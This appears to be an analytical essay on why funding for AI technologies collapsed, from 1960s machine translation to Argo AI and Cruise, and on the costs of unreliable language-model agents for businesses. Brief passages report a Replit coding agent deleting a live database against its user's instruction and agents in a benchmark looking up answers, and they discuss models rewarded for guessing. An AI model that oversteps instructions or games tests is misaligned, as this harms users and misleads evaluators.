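Ford committed $1 billion to Argo AI in 2017, and from 2020 Ford and Volkswagen owned most of it in equal shares. Argo was working on Level 4 autonomy, where a car drives itself in certain places and conditions with no human ready to take over. On 26 October 2022 Ford announced that Argo would close and wrote down its investment by $2.7 billion.

The executives told analysts why that day, in Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022). Jim Farley, the chief executive, said the industry had put more than $100 billion into Level 4, yet "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale". John Lawler, the finance chief, thought a meaningful business was more than five years away. Farley said Level 4 still needed cheap and reliable sensors, software that could run on a limited computer, and neural networks that drove more safely than people do in complicated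 cities. Ford would also have had to pay for depots, detailed maps, a huge fleet, and human drivers for bad weather.

Ford preferred to have the engineers improve driver assistance, including a system that would let drivers take their eyes off the road on some journeys. It could sell this to its existing customers much sooner. Farley said the biggest factor in the decision was his growing confidence in the people who would build it.

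Lawler said Ford had $32 billion in cash and was "not capital constrained." But the plan for Argo had included raising money on the stock market, which Farley said had become much harder. Shares in Aurora, another developer, had fallen about 80% that year, according to Fortune (2022), and Argo could not find other investors.

Volkswagen's chief executive, Oliver Blume, said that "focus and speed count" and that the company wanted to develop new functions as cheaply as possible, according to The Robot Report. Volkswagen was not rejecting driverless vehicles, as its van division was about to name a new partner, according to Euronews' *Volkswagen no longer investing in self-driving startup Argo AI* (2022).

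Ford was waiting partly for a car that drove more safely than a person, so unreliability mattered, mainly because it delayed any profit. Neither carmaker mentioned an accident or said that Argo's cars were dangerous.

### Cruise

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the pedestrian fell in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran the pedestrian over, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. This account comes from the *Order of Suspension* (2023), which the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued on 24 October.

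Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because a stationary car blocks the road, but it is a terrible mistake in the rare collision that leaves someone under the car. A developer's cars could easily drive millions of miles without such a collision.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a safety driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that the video Cruise showed its officials on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned from another agency that the car had moved again. A Cruise spokeswoman said that the company had shown them the full video several times that day, according to a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics. The DMV stood by its order.

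Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. According to Cruise, which published the findings, the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive regulators. But the firm also called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" by senior staff, as quoted in EV inFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry*. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to the programmer Dan Luu's notes on the report.

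Quinn Emanuel's findings suggest that Cruise might have kept its permits if it had been more open. This is uncertain because Quinn Emanuel did not assess whether the cars were safe in general, and the DMV listed their performance as a separate reason for its decision. The DMV also learned of the dragging and Cruise's failure to disclose it at the same time, so the order of events does not show whether either alone would have led it to withdraw the permits.

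Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its staff. GM, which owned about 90% of Cruise, kept funding the company. In June 2024, GM provided another $850 million, and Cruise began driving in Dallas and Houston with safety drivers.

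On 10 December 2024 GM ended its funding for robotaxis. IoT World Today's *GM to Save $1B Annually by Pulling Plug on Self-Driving Taxis* estimates that it had spent about $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. In its announcement, GM (2024) cited the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business, an increasingly competitive market, and its own spending priorities. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year and moved Cruise's engineers to driver assistance, much as Ford had done with Argo's. Some of the outside investors GM talked to were interested, but it decided that the future cost was more than it wanted to bear, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*.

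### Safety, cost and competition for capital

The accident contributed to each of the business reasons GM gave for leaving, although GM left 14 months later and did not mention the accident in its announcement. The accident had made the business slower and more expensive, because Cruise had to stop carrying passengers and start again with safety drivers while Waymo kept expanding. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Cruise had only one major competitor, so the competition GM complained about was largely Waymo. The delay is therefore not enough to show that GM had tolerated the safety problem and left over money.

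Cruise was also a long way from proving that its cars were safe. S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development* reports that the cars had covered about 5 million miles without a driver. Even a perfect record over that distance would show only that they failed less than once in 1.7 million miles. That is useful evidence about injuries, but reaching 300 million miles would have taken 60 times as much driving.

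GM might have left even without the accident, since Ford had abandoned Argo for similar reasons without one. If both companies had had demonstrably safe cars in 2022, they could have started expanding at once, and the long wait that Ford described would have been much shorter, though they would still have had to buy fleets and build depots. Unreliability was therefore probably the largest cause of the delay, but it did not account for the whole cost. Driver assistance made leaving easier because it offered both companies a quicker return from the same engineers.

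Most of the fault also counts as unreliability if we classify errors by what fixes them. Waymo later ran a large service by improving the same broad approach of combining many sensors, detailed maps and neural networks. Bad weather was closer to a capability limit in 2022, because Farley expected to need human drivers for it.

### Waymo

Alphabet kept funding Waymo through all of this, and outside investors joined. A $16 billion round in early 2026 valued the company at $126 billion. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. That month Fortune reported on the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

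Waymo did the analysis itself, but it covers enough miles to be strong evidence about injuries. At 2013 rates, ordinary traffic would have injured about 200 people over 270 million miles. It would have killed only about three, so even with no deaths, Waymo would have been just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

Waymo's cars still make mistakes in unusual situations. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred them from driving themselves on California's freeways, calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, and that this was the second time that year that safety problems had stopped the freeway rides. One car had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo is pausing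 all freeway rides*. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

A second pause in one year suggests that Waymo had not fully fixed the problem the first time. But Waymo could still offer rides on city streets, whereas Cruise had to halt its whole driverless service in 2023. The same kind of error harms a company much less when most of its customers can still use the product.

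### Long and short patience

A delay is more likely to deter investors who require high returns. Suppose a robotaxi business will be worth $20 billion once it works and costs $1 billion a year (roughly what GM expected to save) until then. An investor who requires 20% a year would value the project at $5.0 billion if the wait is five years, but at minus $1.0 billion if it is ten. An investor who requires 8% would still value it at $2.6 billion with a ten-year wait. Five more years of testing would therefore drive away the first investor but not the second, even if both were equally sure that the cars would eventually be safe.

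Elizabeth Todd, a lawyer who works on private equity deals, told Vidal and Gupta that private equity firms want to see growth and a way to sell within five to ten years. Ford estimated that a meaningful business was more than five years away, which would have left those firms little time.

Ford had plenty of cash and GM paid for eight years before it gave up, so wealth alone doesn't explain Alphabet's patience. Alphabet had no carmaking business competing for Waymo's engineers, which probably made waiting easier. It may also have been patient because Waymo was making better progress, in which case reliability was partly a cause of its patience as well as a result. One success cannot show how often waiting succeeds, and Alphabet might have lost its money if Waymo had caused an accident like Cruise's in 2023.

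The outside investors who put money into Waymo in 2024 and 2026 took less of that risk, because the company already had a working service and paying passengers, and much of the wait was over.

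## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Argo AI and Cruise lost their funding mainly because it was taking too long to show that their cars were reliable. No earlier episode has quite the same explanation. The last column of the table is a judgement of how well the dates, documents and comparisons support the main cause listed for each case.

| Episode | Whose money left | Did the system meet its target? | Immediate trigger | Main cause | Confidence |
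|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1960s | CIA and Air Force, later the NSF | Yes for speed; no target for quality | ALPAC report, after earlier cuts | Poor output that cost too much to correct | Fairly high |
| Perceptrons, 1960s | Mainly US military sponsors | No clear target | None clear | Competition from symbolic AI | Moderate |
| Lighthill report, 1973 | Science Research Council | No clear target | The report | Doubts about cost and about one laboratory | Fairly low |
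| Speech understanding, 1976 | DARPA | Yes | End of the five-year plan | Change in what DARPA wanted | Moderate |
| Expert systems and their vendors, from 1987 | Companies using them, vendors' customers and investors | Often yes for the systems; no for sales | Cheaper workstations; loss of key staff | Cost of acquiring and maintaining knowledge; for Lisp machines, cheaper computers | Moderate; high for Lisp machines |
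| Strategic Computing, from 1987 | DARPA | No | Project review and a new office head | Limited capability | Moderate |
| Driverless cars, 2022–24 | Carmakers and outside investors | No | Long wait for profit; Cruise's accident | Slow progress in proving reliability | Moderate |

Some people would dispute the "yes" for speech understanding. Nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance, and the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that some researchers, including managers at DARPA, thought the programme had failed. Harpy's published results meet the written target, but the managers may have been comparing Harpy with the 10,000-word system that DARPA had first wanted.

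### Theoretical limits

If theoretical limits caused the collapses, funders should have withdrawn after learning of them. Only the British cuts clearly happened in that order, and American funders kept funding AI research despite facing the same combinatorial explosion. Machine translation fits weakly, because NSF grants kept rising for years after Bar-Hillel published his argument. Several neural network groups had changed direction before *Perceptrons* came out. Speech understanding contradicts the claim, because Harpy met its designers' goals.

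Driverless cars are unusual among these cases. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock published a calculation showing a limit to how quickly a developer can prove that a car is safe, not to how safely the car can drive. Investment was still rising five years later, in 2021.

A collapse did not always follow when researchers found limits to AI. In the 1970s, researchers applied the new theory of computational complexity to the field. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that the key problems in planning, learning and reasoning turned out to be NP-complete or harder. This was a more rigorous version of Lighthill's complaint, yet interest in the field kept growing.

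Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar make the weaker claim that formal limits had left the leading methods vulnerable before outside shocks arrived. That fits Strategic Computing fairly well. But every AI method so far has had some formal limit, so the claim doesn't help distinguish methods that lost funding from those that kept it.

### Failures in use

Perceptrons, the programs Lighthill reviewed, Harpy and the land vehicle never got beyond laboratories and demonstrations, which contradicts the claim that collapses follow failures in use.

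Problems in use mattered in the other three cases. Correcting translations cost the Air Force too much, companies let their systems' rules go out of date, and Cruise lost its permits after an accident. But funding often survived similar problems. DEC kept paying for XCON despite its early errors, which staff could catch cheaply, and GM funded Cruise for more than a year after the accident. Such problems seem to threaten funding most when nobody can catch or correct them cheaply.

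### Promises

The third claim is that inflated promises lead to a collapse however well the system works. The expert system vendors fit it best, because no plausible product could have met their sales forecasts. Strategic Computing fits only partly, because a better vehicle would have fulfilled the promise. Speech understanding is a counterexample if the promise was the written target. Machine translation is also a counterexample, because it would probably have kept its funding if its output had been good.

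Funding often didn't fall when forecasts failed, either. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. That deadline passed in 1980, just before the expert systems boom. Mitchell also quotes a prediction that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. That didn't happen, but investment still rose in 2021. This second example is weaker because investors may need a year or two to react.

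People also made over-optimistic forecasts about computer graphics and databases, but Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that those technologies eventually surpassed the forecasts. The important factor is the gap between promise and performance, which depends partly on what the system does. Promises help explain how far funding fell more than when it fell.

### Hendler's account of the 1980s

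The computer scientist James Hendler (2008), in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, offered an explanation in which expert systems did not fail. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarizes it as three conditions that came together:

- The US government cut funding for AI research in the 1970s. The effects took five to ten years to appear, because approved projects had to run their course.
- AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to topics where they had made less progress. AI therefore got less credit for its successes.
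- The hardware needed for AI became much cheaper and easier to own, which upset the balance of power within research.

The evidence for the first condition is mixed. According to the National Research Council, the Lighthill report prompted the US Defense Department to set up its own panel on AI, and DARPA then moved money from robotics to military applications. That hurt some laboratories, but it was more a shift in funding than a general cut.

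The delay doesn't fit well either. DARPA left speech research in 1976, and ten years later federal spending on AI research was $252 million, up from $106 million in 1984. It reached $274 million in 1988, while Symbolics' product sales were collapsing. The earlier cuts might still have mattered if they left fewer new methods ready to replace expert systems, but that is hard to check.

Researchers did move on from expert systems. Senator counted paper titles at the main American AI conference and found that expert systems had disappeared from them by the early 1990s, partly because a separate conference for working applications began in 1989. LMI had already been bankrupt for two years when that conference began, so researchers' loss of interest may have been partly a result of the collapse. An insurer also seems unlikely to give up a useful program because academics had stopped writing about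 it.

Cheaper hardware is the best supported of the three conditions, but it mainly explains the fate of the Lisp machine makers. Cheaper machines should have helped companies that sold software, because more customers could afford to run it. Hendler's account better explains why AI lost standing among researchers than why companies gave up their systems.

Other writers put more weight on hype. *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) describes how early successes with expert systems led to unrealistic expectations and then a bust. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) attributes the cuts of the 1960s and 1970s to exaggerated predictions and to problems that were harder than researchers had realized. It also wrongly claims that the ALPAC and Lighthill reports were mostly about neural networks. ALPAC studied translation, and Lighthill's main targets were robots and general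 problem-solving programs.

Hendler and the writers who stress hype disagree about whether expert systems succeeded. If the systems did succeed, people should have kept using them after researchers lost interest, and to some extent they did. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use and that the North American market was worth about $250 million. But that market was less than a third of the size that a 1986 forecast had predicted for 1990. Both sides are therefore partly right, because expert systems could stay in use while investors who had paid for much faster growth lost their money.

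### From a limit to upkeep to abandonment

None of Hendler's conditions concerns upkeep, which probably did more than hype or cheap hardware to make companies give up expert systems. The cost of upkeep may itself have come from a limit of the method, in three steps:

1. A hand-written rule cannot learn, so a person has to change it when the world changes.
2. The owner's costs rise with the number of rules and the speed of change.
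3. If the owner stops paying, the rules go out of date and people stop using the program.

John McCarthy used the word "brittle" for roughly this process. In 1990 he argued, as cited by the National Research Council, that a small advance in knowledge or change in practice could make an expert system obsolete.

Suppose 5% of a program's rules go out of date each year, at random, and a typical decision uses 20 rules. After one year without maintenance, all 20 rules are still correct in only 36% of decisions (0.95²⁰). Some outdated rules won't affect the answer, but users could easily conclude that the program has become unreliable.

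The first step is well supported, but the evidence for the second is weaker because cost also depends on design. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar themselves say that the precise complexity depends on the formalism used to represent the knowledge and the method of reasoning. AT&T kept its configurator's knowledge separate from its search, which let the system handle rapid product changes. The limit made upkeep necessary, but the third step depended on whether managers chose to pay for it. DEC paid for a decade, while other companies neglected small systems that they could probably have afforded to keep.

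### When capability and reliability are the same cause

A company could accurately call a neglected expert system unreliable, limited or too expensive to maintain. The label would not affect its immediate decision to keep or drop the program. A buyer who can accept errors in only 1% of cases will abandon a program that gets 10% wrong, whether the errors come from careless rules or from cases that no rules could handle.

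More work on the same method should steadily reduce errors if the problem is reliability, as it did for XCON. If the problem is capability, errors should stop falling however much anyone spends, which is roughly what happened when Cyc's staff tried to write down common sense.

The cause of a collapse also affects where money goes next. If the systems were unreliable, a more patient funder can succeed with the same approach, as Alphabet did with Waymo. If their capabilities were limited, funding should recover only when researchers find a new method. Neural networks, for example, revived once researchers could train several layers.

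Capability limits are sometimes easier to work around than errors, as when Canada used machine translation only for weather forecasts. But a translator that can't handle "The box was in the pen" gives no warning before it gets the sentence wrong. Users need to know in advance which cases will fail, and they can't work that out from whether the fault is called a limit or an error.

A system can also lose support when it is neither unreliable nor limited in its capabilities. Senator points out that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so even a program that diagnosed perfectly would save little time.

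### Seven cases chosen because funding fell

All seven episodes are in the table because someone withdrew funding. Almost every AI system makes errors, has limits and comes with large promises, so a historian would find all three before almost any collapse, even if none of them had caused it.

Suppose there had been 100 AI technologies, 70 unreliable and 30 reliable, and 10% of each group lost their funding. Unreliability would have made no difference, but seven of the ten collapses would have involved unreliable technology. Someone who studied only the collapses could easily mistake unreliability for the usual cause.

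Harpy alone shows that funding can end without a missed target. But these cases cannot show how often unreliable technologies lose their funding, because they exclude the ones that kept it.

Dictation software is a good example of what is missing. Radiologists have used speech recognition since 1981. In *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports*, du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher (2015) write that the technology had not lived up to early claims of 99% accuracy and large savings. The limited evidence suggested that it made more errors than typists and cost more overall.

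The first version of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program for personal computers, came out in 1997. It was about 75% accurate after 45 minutes of training, according to Live Science's *Speech Recognition Software Finally Works*. If its errors were random, it would have got every word right in about 6% of ten-word sentences. Dragon and IBM still sold more than 75,000 copies of their dictation programs by the end of that year.

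Dragon's managers also made large promises. According to MIT Technology Review's *Enter the Dragon*, they predicted that within five years a computer without voice recognition would seem as primitive as one without a mouse. They were wrong, but the product survived, and by 2007 its accuracy was about 95%.

Dictation software, like machine translation, often needed human correction. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* examined 217 clinical notes and found an error rate of 7.4% in the software's output and 0.4% after transcriptionists corrected it. It also cites a study in which 90% of hospitals planned to expand their use of the technology. Dictation probably fared better partly because its errors are easier to correct. A transcriptionist can listen to the recording, and people correcting their own dictation know what they said, whereas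 correcting a bad translation from Russian may require someone who reads Russian.

DARPA's spending on speech research declined in the late 1990s, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*, even as dictation products were reaching ordinary customers. Whether a study records a collapse or a success might therefore depend on whether it counts only DARPA's money or sales.

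A fair comparison would start with a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as every AI project in an agency's budget for 1980. Gill's survey of expert systems came close, but it started from a catalogue that already favoured successes. For each technology, researchers would need to know how often it failed, how much its errors cost to correct, and how much each group of funders spent every year. They would also need to record cheaper substitutes, tight credit and changes of policy, because these can end funding for reliable technologies too.

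The comparison would need far more than seven cases. If 40% of unreliable technologies and 20% of reliable ones lost their funding within ten years, a study would need about 80 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The seven cases are also not independent. DARPA funded both speech understanding and Strategic Computing, and government money supported many of the expert system vendors' early customers.

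## What unreliable language models cost the companies that use them

Like owners of expert systems in the 1980s, companies that use language models now have to decide whether a program that is usually right is worth running. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the work of checking answers, was the most common concern about AI.

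### The same task five times

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and 26 airline customer service tasks, in which they could change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages the results over both sets of tasks. The least accurate agent succeeded 16.7% of the time and scored 0.69 for overall reliability, where 1 is perfect. The most accurate succeeded 80% of the time and scored 0.85. The researchers call the gains in reliability over the period small. That seems fair for the assistant tasks, where the newest models barely improved. But the most accurate agent's overall reliability score was about half as far from perfect as the least accurate agent's, while its failure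 rate was about three quarters lower.

The agents' scores for getting the same result every time ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Over five runs, a task scores 0.36 if the agent succeeds once or four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds two or three times. If tasks with mixed results were split evenly between these two groups, the most consistent agent gave mixed results on about 16% of tasks and the least consistent on about 56%.

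A model's reliability depends heavily on the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 62.8% on one set of tasks and 79.5% on the other. The consistency score, which also covers the agent's actions and costs, was 0.61 on the first set and 0.84 on the second.

Most agents coped well when a tool failed or a database returned its fields in a different order. Rewording the request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", caused more trouble, and the worst-affected agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy.

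A company could tolerate many of these failures if the agent's confidence showed when it was likely to fail. Recent models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but an accurate average doesn't show which results to check. An agent could report 80% confidence on every task and succeed on 80% of them, and the company still couldn't tell which fifth had failed. Given a random success and a random failure, the most accurate agent had been more confident about the success only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

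These two sets of tasks are a small sample of real work, and the researchers had to fix both. They dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of errors and blocked websites where agents had looked up the answers to the assistant tasks.

Newer models have also fallen short on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

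### Sometimes and nearly always

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

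Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If GPT-5's curve kept that shape at higher success rates, its horizon would be about 9 minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%.

The last figure is only an illustration. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI.

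METR expects time horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates. If they all double every 3.6 months, then in about nine months agents will complete at 80% success the tasks they now complete at 50%. Based on GPT-5's curve, reaching 99% would take nearly two and a half years. On this view, unreliability is mainly a delay, though a long one for a company that needs 99% success now.

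The 50% figure also combines tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A company that knew which tasks belonged to the first group could use GPT-5 for those alone and get almost perfect results, but it is hard to identify them without trying each kind of task several times.

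Real work seems to be harder than METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimate of the best models' 80% horizon with what OpenAI and Google report from their own staff's use of AI. The estimate, on METR's scale, was 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

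Naam had to convert scores from another index to get the 26.7 hours, and some of the tasks that staff attempted may have been impossible for anyone. But even if the ratios are ten times too large, a gap of more than tenfold remains. Errors in METR's human timings are unlikely to explain it, because *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a large systematic error in those timings changes the horizons by a factor of only 2.3.

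A likelier reason is that METR mostly used tasks that a computer can mark. Its November update added some tasks that need judgement, and the models did worse on those. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Why models guess

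Language models sometimes make plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025), a paper mainly from OpenAI, argues that these persist because most tests reward guessing.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and gives one point for each right answer and zero otherwise. A model can reliably answer 60 of them and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 70 on average and gives 30 wrong answers. Developers who train models to do well on such tests will therefore get models that guess. If the test also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would lower the average score to 40, while answering "I don't know" would still score 60. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of the main existing tests to penalize wrong answers,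 because the main tests would still reward guessing if developers only added a few separate tests for hallucination.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a calibrated model must produce some falsehoods about facts it can't work out from other facts, such as birthdays. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the statements it gives a 70% probability are true. The rate of these falsehoods is close to the share of such facts that appeared exactly once in the model's training text.

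The two papers are compatible. Kalai and colleagues agree that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text, produces errors for statistical reasons. They argue that scoring is why later training doesn't remove them. The theorem covers a model that has to produce a birthday, not one that can decline to answer or look it up. Like the theorems about perceptrons, it applies to one method and doesn't rule out other ways of doing the task.

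A model that declined every question would never state a falsehood, but nobody would pay for it. Better scoring can lead models to admit ignorance instead of giving false answers, but it can't supply the knowledge they lack. Models' confidence estimates have improved, which suggests that developers can train for honesty about uncertainty when they try. But models are weak at identifying their own failures, perhaps because this skill is harder to train or because developers have not yet made it a priority.

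### When an error-prone system pays

Whether a given error rate is tolerable depends on what an error costs. Suppose a model gives a right answer with probability *p*. A right answer is worth *V*, a wrong one loses *L*, and each attempt costs *c* to run. Using the model pays if

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c* > 0.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to decide small claims. A right decision is worth $10 (*V*), a wrong one costs $400 (*L*), and each decision costs $1 to run (*c*). If the model is right 90% of the time, the insurer on average gains $9 per claim from right decisions, loses $40 to errors and pays $1 to run the model, for a net loss of $32. The insurer breaks even if the model is right (*L* + *c*)/(*V* + *L*) of the time, which is 401/410, or about 97.8%.

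If a wrong answer cost only $5, a model that was right 40% of the time would break even. A programmer who glances at a suggested line of code and deletes it if it looks wrong is in roughly this situation. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. They add that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when working alone.

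Kalai and colleagues criticize tests that have no penalty for wrong answers. Such tests set *L* at zero in the formula, so models learn to answer questions that the insurer would much rather pass to a person.

The insurer can avoid a loss by having an employee check each decision. Suppose the employee spends $2 worth of time on each decision and catches 90% of the errors, and that a caught error costs nothing further. The average loss from errors drops from $40 to $4, and the insurer gains $9 − $4 − $1 − $2 = $2 per claim. If the employee caught only 85% of the errors, the gain would be zero.

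Using a second model to check the first would cost less than using an employee, but if both models make the same mistakes, the second will approve the wrong answers. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that the best model reliably completed 52% of routine business tasks, that a retry usually repeated the same wrong answer, and that models from rival developers failed the same tasks in the same way. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers, so it benefits if buyers worry about this. However, METR found that GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the longer tasks, which also suggests that many failures recur when a model tries again.

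Even if the result is positive, the insurer might do better to have a person do the work instead. Someone who charged $3 a claim and got 1% of them wrong would be worth $9.90 − $4 − $3 = $2.90 a claim, more than the checked model. Machine translation lost its funding in the 1960s over a comparison of this kind. Today, by contrast, running a model costs so little that the employee's time makes up most of the cost of the checked version.

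### Errors that a pilot misses

The $400 average could include a few very large losses. For example, if 999 of 1,000 errors cost $100 each and the other cost $300,000, the average would still be about $400.

If the insurer runs a pilot on 500 claims with a model that is right 95% of the time, it should see about 25 errors, with only a 2.5% chance that one of them is the expensive kind. The pilot will therefore almost certainly show only $100 errors and an apparent gain of $9.50 − $5 − $1 = $3.50 per claim, when the insurer would actually lose $11.50 per claim on average. Cruise had a similar problem with rare collisions.

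Rabanser and colleagues list cases in which one mistake was far worse than the usual wrong answer. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user told it not to, and a New York City chatbot advised businesses to break the law. In their own airline tests, severe violations were rare in recent models, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

### Fifty steps at 99%

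Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any error ruins the result, an agent completes 50 steps correctly with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. To complete all 50 steps 99% of the time, it would have to average no more than one error in about 5,000 steps.

This calculation assumes that the agent never notices its mistakes. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1% a step, and it finishes correctly about 95% of the time. Checking the work in stages also helps. If a perfect check follows every tenth step and the agent repeats any group of ten that fails, it needs about 55 steps on average to finish. With a single check at the end, it would have to start over after each failure and would need about 83.

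Cheap and accurate checks therefore matter more in long tasks than in short ones. Software often has them, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. This may be one reason agents have progressed faster at coding than at work that needs judgement. A company that asks an agent to plan a marketing campaign has no equivalent test to run partway through.

### Who keeps the system correct

DEC had to pay people to change about half of XCON's rules every year. With a language model, the developer does part of the maintenance and spreads the cost over all its customers. A model can also read the current price list each time it answers a question, so nobody has to write a rule when a price changes. The company still has to keep the price list correct, and may do it badly if nobody is assigned to it.

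The other work left to the customer is mostly testing. Rabanser and colleagues point out that companies move their databases, software suppliers change the format of their data, and staff revise the documents an agent relies on. An agent that passed its tests in January can therefore get worse by June without anyone changing the agent itself, so they recommend repeating the tests regularly.

Replacing the model is a bigger change. Models differ so much in their sensitivity to wording that instructions employees refined for the old model may work less well with the new one. An XCON programmer who changed one rule could at least read the others to look for conflicts. A company that receives a new model can't inspect what has changed inside it, so it has to test every important use again.

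These tests need to be large. For the insurer, a drop in accuracy from 98% to 95% would turn a gain of 80 cents per claim into a loss of $11.50. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual significance level, the insurer would have to test each version on about 590 claims, whereas DEC tested R1 on 50 orders.

If a specialist took five minutes to mark each claim, at $60 an hour, testing one version would cost about $2,950. An insurer with 1,000 claims a month would need almost four months of gains to cover that, while one with 100,000 would recover it in about a day. As with XCON, upkeep costs least per decision for a company that makes the same decision very often. But the smallest firms can use a model without formal tests if an employee reads everything it writes.

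A small company is also less likely to end up like the owners of expert systems whose only developer had left, because its instructions to the model are in ordinary English, which a new employee can read and edit. Neglected instructions should therefore be easier to fix than neglected Lisp rules were, though the new employee may not know why the old one chose a particular wording.

### Did 95% of pilots fail?

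*The GenAI Divide* (2025), from MIT's NANDA research project, gives the best-known figure on companies' returns from generative AI. It reported that companies had invested $30–40 billion, yet 95% of organizations were "getting zero return". If that were accurate, few buyers would have a reason to continue.

The report uses its figure for several different claims: that 95% of organizations get no return, that 5% of pilots are "extracting millions in value" while the rest have no measurable effect on profits, and that 5% of custom-built tools reach production. A company whose pilot earned $200,000 a year would not be among the 95% in the first claim, but its pilot would not be among the successful 5% in the second.

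Another result in the report is hard to reconcile with the third claim. According to BigDATAwire, tools that companies developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools they built alone. Any mix of the two would give an overall rate of at least 33%, not 5%, unless "deployment" is a much lower standard than "production". BigDATAwire also objects that the report counted a pilot as a failure if it brought some benefit but no sustained profit.

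General-purpose models did far better than custom tools. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) interprets a chart in the MIT NANDA report as showing that 80% of companies had looked into general-purpose models and 40% had put them into use. Half of the companies that looked into these models therefore adopted them, a respectable rate for a new technology. Futuriom attributes the 95% figure to the smaller group that had tried tools for specific tasks, and notes that the chart does not give the sample sizes.

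Accounts of the research also differ. Sanders describes 52 interviews, 150 survey responses gathered at four conferences, and a review of 300 publicly announced projects. Fortune (2025) reports 150 interviews, a survey of 350 employees, and the 300 projects. If the 5% came from 52 organizations, it would represent two or three of them, and the true share could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. The people surveyed at the conferences may also not know what their companies' projects earn.

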